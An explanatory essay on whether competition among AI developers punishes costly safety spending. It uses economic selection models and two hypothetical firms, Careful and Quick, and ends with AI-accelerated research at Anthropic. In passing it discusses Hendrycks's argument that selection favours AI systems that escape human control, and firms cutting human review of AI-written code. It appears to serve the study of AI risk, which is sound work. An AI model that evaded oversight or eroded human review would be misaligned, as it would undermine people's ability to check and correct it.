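# When competition punishes costly AI safety and when developers can absorb the cost

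## What does it mean for a market to select against costly safety?

Market selection is the process by which more profitable firms grow and less profitable ones shrink, close or change their conduct. Economists have long used the idea to explain why surviving firms tend to act in profitable ways, even when few of their managers could say why those ways are profitable. Some researchers who worry about advanced AI have concluded from it that an AI company that spends more on safety than its rivals will lose to them.

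Two AI developers, Careful and Quick, have equally good staff, the same amount of computing power and similar customers. Both are frontier developers, meaning they train models at or near the highest capability available. Careful holds each new model back for extra testing and gives part of its computing power to safety research, while Quick does neither. A developer's *safety cost* is the money, computing power, delay or lost sales it accepts to make its systems safer than the market requires. If nothing makes up for Careful's safety cost, it has less to spend on its next model and grows more slowly. The *growth gap*, s, is the difference in yearly logarithmic growth between the two companies that the safety cost causes. If Quick's revenue grows by 110% in a year and Careful's by 100%, then s = ln(2.10) − ln(2.00), or about 0.05, and Careful's revenue has fallen by about 5% relative to Quick's.

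Careful can fall behind Quick without failing. It might close, shrink, start to behave like Quick, or survive for decades as a slightly smaller company than it could have been. The likely outcome depends on how strict the market is, and the economists who developed the selection argument disagreed about that.

### Alchian's argument and Friedman's stronger one

In the 1940s, economists argued over whether businessmen make decisions using the cost calculations in textbooks. Armen Alchian thought the dispute was irrelevant, according to Clément Levallois's *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (2008). Alchian gave his own answer in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950).

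Alchian starts from uncertainty. Each action a manager could take has a spread of possible outcomes, and the spreads of different actions overlap. One plan may have a higher average return but a wider spread than another, and it makes no sense to ask which of the two is "the maximum". So a manager cannot work out what to do from the instruction to maximise profit.

Nobody can work out the best action, so firms do different things and the market then selects among them. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, even though the travellers didn't know. If the petrol moves to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even if no traveller changes route. Realised profit plays the same role for firms as petrol does for the travellers.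 Profitable firms survive and firms that lose money disappear, whether their results came from reasoning or luck.

Two details of this test matter for Careful. First, the standard is relative and fairly low. A firm needs positive profits against its actual competitors, and Alchian compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if all of them loaf. Second, only profit already made counts. Suppose Quick runs a one-in-a-hundred risk each year of an accident that would ruin it. In most years its accounts will look better than Careful's and the market will reward it. Alchian remarks that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky rather than to careful gatherers of facts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal analysis of frontier AI, similarly concludes that for many AI firms the threat to survival that stands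 out is falling behind competitors, since catastrophic liability is rare and uncertain.

Luck can also keep a firm going for a long time. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. A company's long survival is therefore poor evidence that its conduct suits the market unless we also know how many companies started out.

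The prediction is about firms as a group, and no single firm has to change for it to hold. Suppose that wages rise and every businessman tells a surveyor that he has not adjusted his workforce. They may all be telling the truth. The firms that happened to use less labour now have lower costs than their competitors and are more likely to survive, so the average firm ends up using less labour. In the same way, the AI industry could become less careful about safety even if every executive truthfully denied having cut it.

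Later in the paper, Alchian drops the assumption that managers act at random and gives them some foresight, which they mostly use to copy. They adopt what successful firms have in common, partly because nobody can tell them the best course and partly because copying spares them a decision that would look inexcusable if it went wrong. Trial and error is a weaker guide because a manager can tell whether a change helped only if conditions stay stable long enough to compare results. In this theory, imitation corresponds to heredity in biology, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. Managers may, however, copy the wrong thing. If Quick releases its models early but does well because it has better data, its rivals may still copy the early releases.

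In 1953, Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit, much as one can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that he knows the physics. He argued that natural selection among firms supports this assumption. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) presents his claim alongside Alchian's and adds a 1951 argument by Alchian's colleague Stephen Enke. Enke argued that where firms compete hard, only those that come close to the best possible result earn the normal profit they need to survive.

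If Enke and Friedman are right, any safety cost that brings in no money will eventually put Careful out of business, whereas on Alchian's version Careful can spend on safety until its profits fall to zero. *Rent* is profit above what keeps a firm in business, and *slack* is the resources that managers can spend on aims other than profit without endangering the firm. A developer with rent has slack, and can put some of it into safety. Blume and Easley also point out that selection can only work on behaviour that some firm displays, so Quick, a real rival, threatens Careful, but an imaginary developer that spends nothing on safety does not.

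Blume and Easley describe two ways a losing firm leaves the market. A firm that lives on its own earnings uses them up, and a firm that needs outside money finds that investors will not provide it. A developer that buys computing power with investors' money is more exposed to the second danger, so its survival depends on what investors believe as well as on what it earns. Later formal work, which Blume and Easley survey, finds that selection favours profit maximisers in some model economies but not in others.

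### Penrose's objection

In 1952, the economist Edith Penrose attacked the analogy between firms and biological organisms. According to Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, she argued that an analogy explains something only if the two processes have enough in common, and that firms differ from organisms in the most important respect because people run them and make deliberate decisions. She also thought the analogy did political harm by drawing attention away from ethics and public policy and giving the growth of firms what she called an "aura of 'naturalness' and even inevitability".

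Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory stood without the analogy, which he had added because readers of a draft found it helpful. This seems right for elimination, since Careful will close if it makes losses and runs out of money, whatever its managers intended. It is a weaker defence of imitation, because particular people decide whether Careful copies Quick, and they can refuse or ask the government to bind both companies. Alchian also never made clear what keeps a firm's behaviour the same over time, as genes do for an organism. Levallois notes that critics judged this gap serious. An AI company can rewrite its safety policy quickly, which makes it easier for Careful to escape elimination by dropping its precautions.

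Penrose later came to praise evolutionary work in economics, but her warning about inevitability still applies to the AI debate. When developers say "competition forces us to", they may be describing a real constraint or excusing a choice.

### Exit, loss of share, and becoming less careful

People who say that the market punishes safety may mean one of three things. Careful may exit, by closing or selling itself. It may keep operating but lose share, so that its practices cover a shrinking part of the industry. Or it may stay competitive by becoming less careful. The first two cases are *elimination*, and the third is *imitation*.

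An example with invented numbers shows why they are easy to confuse. Two developers, Careful and Quick, each hold half the market. Careful spends 10% of its budget on safety and Quick spends 2%, so the average, weighted by market share, is 6%.

| What happens | Careful's market share | Careful's safety spending | Industry average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 50% | 10% | 6% |
| Careful loses share | 25% | 10% | 4% |
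| Careful exits | 0% | none | 2% |
| Careful copies Quick halfway | 50% | 6% | 4% |
| Careful copies Quick fully | 50% | 2% | 2% |

The industry average falls to 4% whether Careful loses half its share or copies Quick halfway, and to 2% whether it vanishes or copies Quick completely. In symbols, let q be a firm's market share, z its safety spending as a share of its budget, and let a prime mark the value after the change. The change in the industry average is then

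Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z).

The first sum measures elimination, in which market share moves between firms that keep their habits, and the second measures imitation, in which firms change their habits. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait changes in a population, though the equation itself doesn't refer to genes.

Telling the cases apart requires looking at individual firms. Some AI companies, such as Anthropic, are safety-branded, meaning they present unusual care about risk as part of their identity. If such a company survives, that is evidence against the prediction that careful firms will leave the market, but it doesn't show whether the company became less careful in order to survive.

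### The argument as AI researchers make it

Dan Hendrycks (2023) gave an early and full statement of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He argues that AI systems meet all three because there will be many different systems, developers build new ones out of old ones, and users adopt some more than others. On his account, competition then favours systems that win users and resources, whether or not those systems are good for people. Even if some developers care about safety, he says, others will be tempted to take shortcuts for a competitive edge. He grants that developers can make money by making models safer, but thinks the demand for performance outweighs this incentive.

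Hendrycks uses a short history of the field as evidence, arguing that each step improved performance but reduced human control. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its reasoning was much harder to follow. Large language models then acquired abilities that their makers had not planned, including some dangerous ones.

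That history shows a whole field giving up transparency for capability. It includes no case of a careful company losing to a careless one, and Hendrycks is mostly concerned with selection among AI systems, many generations of which can come from a single firm. One of his examples even points the other way. Internet Explorer lost its users, he writes, partly because it had a reputation for being unstable and open to security threats, and Microsoft then built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome, the safer rival that had beaten it. Users in that market could see at least some of the danger and left partly because of it.

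*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts more weight on imitation. When one company cuts its safety testing to release sooner, the others feel pressure to match it. All of them end up investing less in safety than they would like, while their relative positions stay about the same. In this version, no company leaves the market, and none has to gain market share.

The most widely backed current statement, in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), is more guarded. The report, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, lists competition among the market failures that make AI risk hard to manage. Firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages" against firms that put speed first, and a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. That passage does not predict that careful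 firms will close, or estimate how much market share a developer loses by testing for an extra month. Bengio and colleagues also note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence on whether these work in the long run. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is equally cautious. It says that competition can lead sensible actors to a less safe collective result but does not always reduce safety, and that anyone who claims it has done so in a particular setting has to show this for that setting.

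### What the argument needs

The market selects against Careful only if its safety cost is real and lasting, customers don't cover it, and rivals don't bear the same cost.

The usual example of a real cost is the "alignment tax", which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a burden of computing power and time that slows development. Some of the safety spending that companies report would not count. If customers would leave without a safeguard, Quick has to provide it too, so it is an ordinary cost of doing business.

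The duration of a safety cost matters because growth compounds. A single delay that costs Careful 5% of its revenue leaves it about 5% behind Quick if the two grow equally fast afterwards. A growth gap of 0.05 that persists for ten years leaves it about 39% behind. Alchian similarly predicted that firms suited to new conditions become dominant only if those conditions last "very long". In an industry that changes as fast as AI, those conditions may change before the firms they disadvantage have failed.

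Whether customers cover the cost of safety depends on who is harmed when something goes wrong. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models companies that hand resources to AI agents. When an agent diverts those resources from production, the company that deployed it loses income, so the company has a reason to pay for a better-behaved agent. When the agent also harms other companies, investors in AI do not bear the whole loss. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about harm to people who never bought the product, such as the victims of fake intimate images.

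*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. In the model, competition generally pushes the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because others capture part of the benefit. If real markets resemble the model, the premise that markets select against costly safety is weakest for companies that sell finished products and strongest for frontier developers that sell their models to other firms.

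If a law or an industry standard requires Quick to run the same tests, Careful is no longer behind, because everyone in Alchian's race runs a little slower. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggested that developers could form a jointly owned insurer, police one another through it and set minimum standards. The survey also records the view that developers will want to avoid an AI equivalent of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident because of the backlash from the public and regulators. Such a backlash would probably hurt Careful as well as Quick. Careful cannot protect itself from that by spending more on its own models, so it has a reason to want rules that bind Quick too.

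## When does a small cost disadvantage drive a firm out?

How fast a careful firm loses market share depends mostly on how much faster its competitors grow, but whether it survives depends on whether it can pay its bills. The same safety cost can therefore leave one firm somewhat smaller and force another to close.

### How a growth gap moves market shares

Biologists use the replicator equation to track a population in which some types multiply faster than others. For firms, it is

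dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ), where ḡ = Σxⱼgⱼ.

Here xᵢ is the market share of firm i, gᵢ is the yearly logarithmic growth of its revenue, and ḡ is the average growth of all firms, weighted by their shares. A firm gains share when it grows faster than the market and loses share when it grows more slowly. This follows from the definition of market share. Economists disagree about why growth rates differ and whether the differences last.

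If Careful and Quick are the only firms and the growth gap between them is s, Careful's share x changes according to

dx/dt = −s·x(1 − x).

If the two firms start with equal market shares and s stays constant, Careful's share after t years is 1/(1 + eˢᵗ). The decline is fastest at the start and slows as Careful shrinks. With s = 0.04, Careful loses about one percentage point in the first year and takes about 55 years to fall to a tenth of the market. Its share never reaches zero, so a growth gap alone does not make a firm close. The equation also leaves out imitation, because it holds each firm's conduct fixed.

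### Growth out of retained earnings

*Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (Winter, 1964) and *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982) link costs to growth through retained earnings, the profits a firm reinvests instead of paying to its owners. A firm with lower costs earns more on each sale, so it can buy more capacity and sell more the next year, which raises its profits again.

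As Blume and Easley explain in their survey, Winter and Nelson's model assumes that prices are fixed and that every firm has access to the same technology. A firm's margin therefore doesn't change as it or its rivals grow, and no firm can offset wasteful practices with better technology. As a result, one way of running a firm is always the most profitable, and the firms that follow it eventually dominate the market.

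Suppose that Careful and Quick each have yearly revenue of $1 billion, reinvest all their profit, and gain a dollar of yearly revenue from each dollar reinvested. Quick's profit margin is 30%. Careful's would be the same, but a safety cost of five points reduces it to 25%. A year later Quick's revenue is $1.30 billion and Careful's is $1.25 billion, so

s = ln(1.30/1.25) = ln(1.04) ≈ 0.04.

Quick's revenue grows by 4% a year relative to Careful's. After ten years, Quick is about 1.5 times as large as Careful, and Careful's share has fallen from 50% to about 40%. After twenty years, its share is about 31%. But Careful has also grown to more than eighty times its original size by then, so its owners may be content despite the lost share.

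The result depends on how much revenue each reinvested dollar adds. If it added three dollars, the growth gap would be about 0.08, and Careful's share would fall to just over 30% in ten years instead of twenty. The same safety cost therefore reduces Careful's share faster in a fast-growing industry. The example also assumes that a reinvested dollar adds as much revenue for a small firm as for a large one. If it added more for a large firm, the growth gap would widen as Quick pulled ahead.

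The outcome also depends on how much profit the owners withdraw. If Quick paid a sixth of its profit in dividends, it would reinvest 25% of its revenue, the same percentage as Careful, and the two firms would grow at the same rate. If Quick paid out more, Careful would gain market share despite its higher costs.

### The same cost at a thinner margin

If the margins are instead 4% for Quick and minus 1% for Careful, the safety cost is still five percentage points, but Careful loses $10 million a year on revenue of $1 billion. If it has $50 million in the bank and stays the same size, it runs out of money in five years unless someone outside the firm covers the losses.

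Suppose a backer covers Careful's loss and no more. Careful's revenue then stands still while Quick's grows by 4% a year, so the growth gap is ln(1.04), the same as when the margins were 30% and 25%. Yet Careful was a prosperous smaller firm with those margins, and here it is insolvent without help. We therefore can't tell from the growth gap whether Careful will close. That depends on how its safety cost compares with the margin it would have had without that cost.

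Quick may be able to reduce margins deliberately. In the first market, it could cut its price until it barely broke even, and Careful, with its higher costs, would then lose money on each sale. Quick would give up profit, but *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989) argues that a firm that does this can outlast its competitors if it harms them more than itself. Careful could likewise support a safety rule that cost it a little and cost Quick much more. Either tactic requires a firm large enough to affect its rivals' profits.

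### Why maximising dividends can kill a firm

Earnings in these examples are predictable. Dutta and Radner's *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999) studies firms with uncertain earnings and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Friedman's.

In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm has a stock of capital, which we can think of as cash. Earnings flow in, varying at random around an average, and dividends flow out. The firm fails when the stock reaches zero. Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected total of dividends, with later dividends discounted because investors prefer money sooner. They reject the simpler definition based on earnings because a firm that maximised the discounted value of its earnings would never pay its investors anything.

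The best dividend policy is then to set a ceiling on the firm's capital. The owner takes nothing while capital is below the ceiling and withdraws any excess at once. A dollar left in the firm protects it against a run of losses, but that protection is worth less the more capital the firm already has, so above the ceiling the owner prefers to take the dollar himself.

Under this policy, the firm's capital can never rise above the ceiling. Each time it gets there, there is some chance, perhaps tiny, that a run of losses will wipe it out before it returns. Because the firm faces that chance again and again, Dutta and Radner prove, it is certain to fail and its expected lifetime is finite, however much capital it starts with.

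An owner who takes a steady dividend smaller than the firm's average earnings does better on this score. If average yearly earnings are m, the yearly dividend is w, the starting capital is y and the variance of a year's earnings is v, the probability that the firm survives forever is

1 − exp[−2(m − w)y/v].

A firm with $50 million in starting capital, and annual earnings that average $10 million with a standard deviation of $20 million, has a 39% chance of never failing if it pays $8 million a year in dividends. Cutting dividends to $5 million raises the chance to 71%, and doubling the starting capital as well raises it to 92%. The firm's capital tends to grow because it pays out less than it earns on average, so any given run of losses becomes less dangerous over time.

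This only partly helps Careful, because money spent on safety leaves the firm just as a dividend does. If Careful spends $3 million a year on safety and pays $2 million in dividends, it is as likely to survive as a firm that spends nothing on safety and pays $5 million in dividends. Both are more likely to survive than a firm that pays out everything above a ceiling. Safety spending improves Careful's odds of survival only if it raises average earnings or makes them steadier. In the example with $5 million of dividends, spending an extra $1 million a year on safety would raise the chance of survival from 71% to 74% if it cut the variance of earnings by a quarter.

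Dutta and Radner show that investors would refuse to fund anyone except profit maximisers only if others could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. If the market requires a return of 8% and a firm is productive enough to offer 12%, its owner can give investors their 8% and do as he likes with the rest, unless investors can put all their money into copies that pay 12%. Copying with a delay is not enough. When new firms keep arriving, the profit maximisers keep failing while the firms that can last forever accumulate, so after a long time practically all the survivors are firms that never maximised profit.

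This seems to contradict Winter and Nelson because the two models define profit differently. Winter and Nelson count earnings as profit, and a firm that maximises earnings and keeps them grows fastest. Dutta and Radner count what the owners take out.

The result is a limited guide to AI companies. The "finite" time it refers to may be centuries. Another company might also buy a firm that holds a lot of cash and replace its managers. Most importantly, the firms in Dutta and Radner's model compete for investors' money but not for customers. Dutta and Radner mention preliminary work suggesting that competition for customers would not guarantee the survival of profit maximisers either, but their proof does not cover that case.

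### Selection without efficiency

*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) keeps the retained-earnings mechanism but lets prices change as firms grow and shrink. Owners in the model decide each period how much revenue to consume and how much to reinvest in the firm. If two owners are equally patient and one's firm consistently earns a higher return, the other firm's share of capital goes to zero, even if the firms are in different industries. However, a more patient owner reinvests more, which can make up for a lower return, as in the earlier case where Quick pays large dividends.

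They also find that selection cannot remove a firm that is the only producer of a good people want. As the firm shrinks, its good becomes scarce and the price rises until production is profitable again. Careful would have this protection if it sold something that customers could not get from Quick. A product only somewhat different from Quick's would protect it less, because customers would switch once the price rose far enough.

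So far this supports Friedman, since profit maximisers win if their owners are patient enough. But Blume and Easley show that this doesn't guarantee that the surviving firms will serve consumers efficiently, a conclusion Friedman's followers also wanted to draw. In one example, people want two goods together, as they might want coffee and milk. One firm makes mostly coffee and the other almost only milk, and both maximise profit given their capital. When the coffee firm has too much capital, it makes too much coffee, the price drops and the firm shrinks. The milk firm then overproduces. If people dislike having one good without the other strongly enough, these swings never die out, and the economy never settles on the mix of goods that would suit people best.

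In another of the paper's examples, four firms make the two goods, and a combination of the first two could produce more of both from the same inputs than the other two can. When the goods are strongly complementary, only the inefficient pair survives. A newcomer with the first firm's better technology loses its capital, even if it starts with a third of the total capital.

Compounding probably explains much of this. A firm that grows by 50% and then shrinks by 40% ends up 10% smaller, even though its average yearly change is positive. When prices move, a firm that specialises in one good suffers larger swings than a firm that produces a more even mix of goods. Blume and Easley note that if the two efficient firms merged, they could divide their capital sensibly and would drive the others out.

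The models sold by rival AI developers mostly replace one another instead of being used together, so there is no special reason to expect these cycles between them. But for them too, which conduct is profitable depends on current prices, and those depend on who else is in the market. If Quick displaced Careful, that would show that Quick's conduct was profitable at the prices of the time, not that the market was better off without Careful's precautions.

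### An owner who pays for a preference

In 1957, the economist Gary Becker analysed employers who were willing to give up money to avoid hiring workers from a group they disliked. These employers pay more for labour than they have to, which lowers their profits. A developer that spends extra to make its AI safe has a far better motive, but the effect on its profits is similar.

Suppose one person owns Careful, which has revenue of $1 billion a year. If precautions lower its margin from 30% to 25%, he earns $250 million a year instead of $300 million, and he can keep paying the $50 million for as long as he wants. If they lower its margin from 4% to minus 1%, he has to put in $10 million a year of his own money. In both cases he also forgoes a higher sale price, because a buyer who planned to drop the precautions would pay more for the company than it is worth to someone who would keep them.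 He can refuse such an offer, but his heirs or later shareholders may accept it.

If Becker is right, costly preferences should weaken when competition removes the rents that pay for them. Sandra Black sets out how to test this in *Competition and Discrimination* (1999). In theory, firms in an already competitive industry cannot afford to discriminate, so more competition should reduce discrimination most where firms used to be sheltered from competition.

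Until the mid-1970s, regulations sheltered American banks from competition by limiting their ability to enter new markets. States gradually lifted these limits over the next 25 years. Black and Strahan (2001), in *The Division of Spoils*, found that men's wages in banking fell by about 12% after deregulation and women's by 3%, so women's pay rose by about 10% relative to men's. This is what we would expect if banks had been sharing their rents with staff, particularly men, until competition reduced those rents.

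This is good evidence that firms can indulge a costly preference while they have rents and do so less when the rents shrink. It is weaker evidence for selection, because the wage figures are equally consistent with discriminating banks closing or losing business to others and with those banks staying open and changing how they paid people. Deregulation also had effects outside banking. Popov and Zaharia (2017) found that it narrowed the gap between men and women in local labour markets, partly because employers needed more workers and drew women into jobs. But higher demand for labour would not explain why men's wages in banking fell, which Becker's account can explain.

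### When the argument holds

The strict version of the selection argument holds in at least one model. *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo, 2009) describes an industry that one new firm enters each period, whether or not there is profit to make. Each firm picks its output at random, never changes it, and leaves once its accumulated losses exceed its accumulated profits. No firm tries to maximise anything, yet the only firms that survive in the long run are those that have the best technology and the most favourable demand and happened to choose the most profitable output.

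Luo's proof requires firms that are tiny relative to the market, a low cost of entry and a very long time. Under these conditions, new firms keep entering and pushing prices down until only the best can cover their costs. Frontier AI is far from meeting these conditions because it has few developers and each needs an enormous amount of computing power to start. A frontier developer may therefore keep a profit margin that competition would have eliminated among Luo's firms.

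Careful loses market share to Quick if its safety cost persists, customers see little difference between the two products, and Careful does not offset this disadvantage by reinvesting more of its profit or getting more growth from each dollar. Careful closes only if the safety cost also exceeds the margin it would otherwise have earned, and its cash runs out before conditions improve or someone agrees to fund its losses. With a safety cost of five percentage points, Careful starts to lose money when Quick's margin falls below 5%.

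## Can increasing returns turn a small cost gap into a decisive one?

In the examples so far, a reinvested dollar has added as much revenue for a small firm as for a large one. But AI development may have *increasing returns*, meaning that being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. A safety cost that would otherwise take decades to matter could then decide which firm dominates the market within a few years.

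### Arthur's model of competing technologies

In 1890, Alfred Marshall guessed that if several firms with increasing returns competed, the market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", but he couldn't tell which firm that would be. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, Arthur got round this problem in the 1980s by treating market growth as a process that chance events can steer.

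*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) describes a market with two technologies, A and B, each of which improves as more people adopt it. Customers arrive one at a time in random order, and some naturally prefer A while others prefer B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each customer values his favourite 10 points above the other and that every earlier sale adds one point to a technology's value. While sales are close, everyone buys his favourite, and the lead can change repeatedly. Once A is more than 10 sales ahead, even customers who naturally prefer B get more from A, so every later customer buys A and the market is locked in.

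Even someone who knew every customer's tastes couldn't have predicted the winner, because the outcome depends on who happens to arrive early. A may win even if B would have improved faster with the same number of users and been better in the long run. A modest subsidy for B may also come too late. If A is 50 sales ahead, a subsidy worth 5 points to each customer who chooses B won't change any customer's choice.

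The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that history can decide which product wins, but they doubt that markets often get stuck with one that people know is worse and could afford to replace. IIASA, the Austrian research institute that published an early version of Arthur's model, cites the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS videotape as inferior products that won. Liebowitz and Margolis disputed both examples. They pointed out that VHS had the longer recording time, which buyers wanted. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they argued that the best-known evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard was unreliable and that a later government test found no case for retraining typists.

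Their broader argument is that the owner of a much better product has a reason to break the lock-in, by selling at a loss to early customers or paying them to switch. Nobody in Arthur's basic model has that reason, because nobody owns the technologies. AI models do have owners, often with investors willing to fund losses, so the objection applies to AI, but it is less reassuring about safety. If Careful's precautions mostly protect people who never buy its product, customers gain little by switching back to it, and Careful could still be shut out of a market where customers get what they want.

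### Adding feedback to the two-firm example

Let x be the natural logarithm of Careful's size divided by Quick's, so that x is zero when they are equal and negative when Careful is behind. With feedback,

dx/dt = −s + ax.

The growth gap s is still 0.04. The new number, a, measures how a lead affects growth. If a is 0.5, a firm that is 10% larger than its rival grows nearly 5% a year faster because of its size. If a is negative, the smaller firm grows faster. If the firms start at the same size, x after t years is −(s/a)(eᵃᵗ − 1), and Careful's share is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

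| a | Effect of a lead | Careful's share after 5 years | After 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | 45% | 40% |
| 0.5 | Feeds itself | 29% | Almost 0% |
| −0.5 | Shrinks as the follower catches up | 48% | 48% |

The sign of a matters more than the size of s. With a = 0.5, Careful falls to a tenth of the market in less than seven years instead of about 55, and cutting the safety cost by three quarters extends that to only a little over nine years. With a = −0.5, Careful's share would never fall below 40%, even if the growth gap were five times as large.

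Feedback also changes the effect of a single delay when the two firms are otherwise equal. If a is 0.5, a delay that puts Careful 5% behind reduces its share to about 35% in five years. If a is −0.5, the gap almost disappears.

Increasing returns can also protect Careful. With a = 0.5 and s = 0.04, Careful pulls away from Quick despite its safety cost if it starts more than about 8% larger. A careful company with a slight lead may gain more from increasing returns than a careless follower does.

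The equation is an approximation, since no feedback keeps the same strength forever. In practice, *a* is the sum of several feedback loops, some of which help the leader and some the follower.

### Revenue, data and customers

A better model brings in more revenue, which buys computing power for the next one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call it self-evident that this already happens inside individual AI firms. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, far more than a small competitor could promise.

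But Cunningham and colleagues also note that developers fund most of their spending with investors' money, which depends more on expected revenue than on current revenue. A smaller developer can therefore buy as much computing power as a larger one if investors expect it to earn enough later. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Anthropic was the smaller company for most of that time, so size alone did not determine which grew faster. Its smaller size may still have been a disadvantage that its products made up for.

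Usage data could form another loop, because a developer with many users sees where its model fails and can train on what it learns. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most progress in AI algorithms is really progress in data, which would make this advantage large. But a developer with few users can buy data from suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI, or use its own models to help build practice tasks. Developers publish almost nothing about their spending on data, so outsiders can't tell how much the loop contributes.

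Developers also learn by doing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments to find out what works, and only 10% for final training runs. An experienced developer has already run such experiments, which gives it an advantage as long as rivals don't learn the results.

Customers who have built software around one model must test and adjust that software before they move to another. This should protect a leader, but perhaps not by much. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz considers this a slowdown and attributes it largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals'. If customers found it very hard to switch, a few months of weaker models should have slowed revenue growth only slightly. But the growth figure doesn't distinguish customers who left from new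 customers who chose a rival, and only those who left had to switch.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Safety researchers worry most about the feedback loop in AI research itself. If a developer's models make its researchers faster, each better model brings the next one sooner. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

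The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

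METR is confident that a faster increase in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guesses AI use accounts for about 80% of it. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

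Faster progress may have causes other than AI-assisted research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR likewise thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

A developer can speed up without pulling away from its rivals. The question for Careful is whether the leading firm improves faster *because* it is ahead. Cunningham and colleagues offer a closely related test. They call acceleration self-sustaining if better technology makes technology improve faster while staff and computing power stay fixed. If two developers have equal resources and learn nothing from each other, a technical lead widens under the same condition. If new ideas get harder to find faster than AI helps to find them, the leader slows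 down and the gap narrows.

They calculate that the loop sustains itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, raises research productivity by at least about 15%. By their estimates, 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, which adds about 0.065 points to the index. Those 0.065 points must then produce another 1% of research effort, which works out to about 15% per point.

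The paper estimates the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude's score had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was uncertain and perhaps zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop was roughly 60% as strong as it needed to be. The engineers probably overstated their gain, which would make the loop even weaker. But the gain per point also seems to be rising, and the estimate predates METR's findings about Anthropic's newest internal models. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers behind the paper call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

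The doubling that METR found doesn't settle the matter either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold and concludes that progress can be rapid below it, and that a system can cross it before any acceleration is visible.

Bottlenecks could also weaken the loop. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code. This is an instance of Amdahl's law. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, even instant coding can only double their output. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples, so early gains are weak evidence of how they will do on harder problems. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small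 language model that people had already optimised heavily, and the AI models made only small contributions. At Anthropic, METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times and isn't confident.

Human review is a precaution as well as a bottleneck. If Quick checks its models' code less than Careful does, Careful's extra review will put it at a greater disadvantage as AI does more of the research. Automation could then increase s as well as a.

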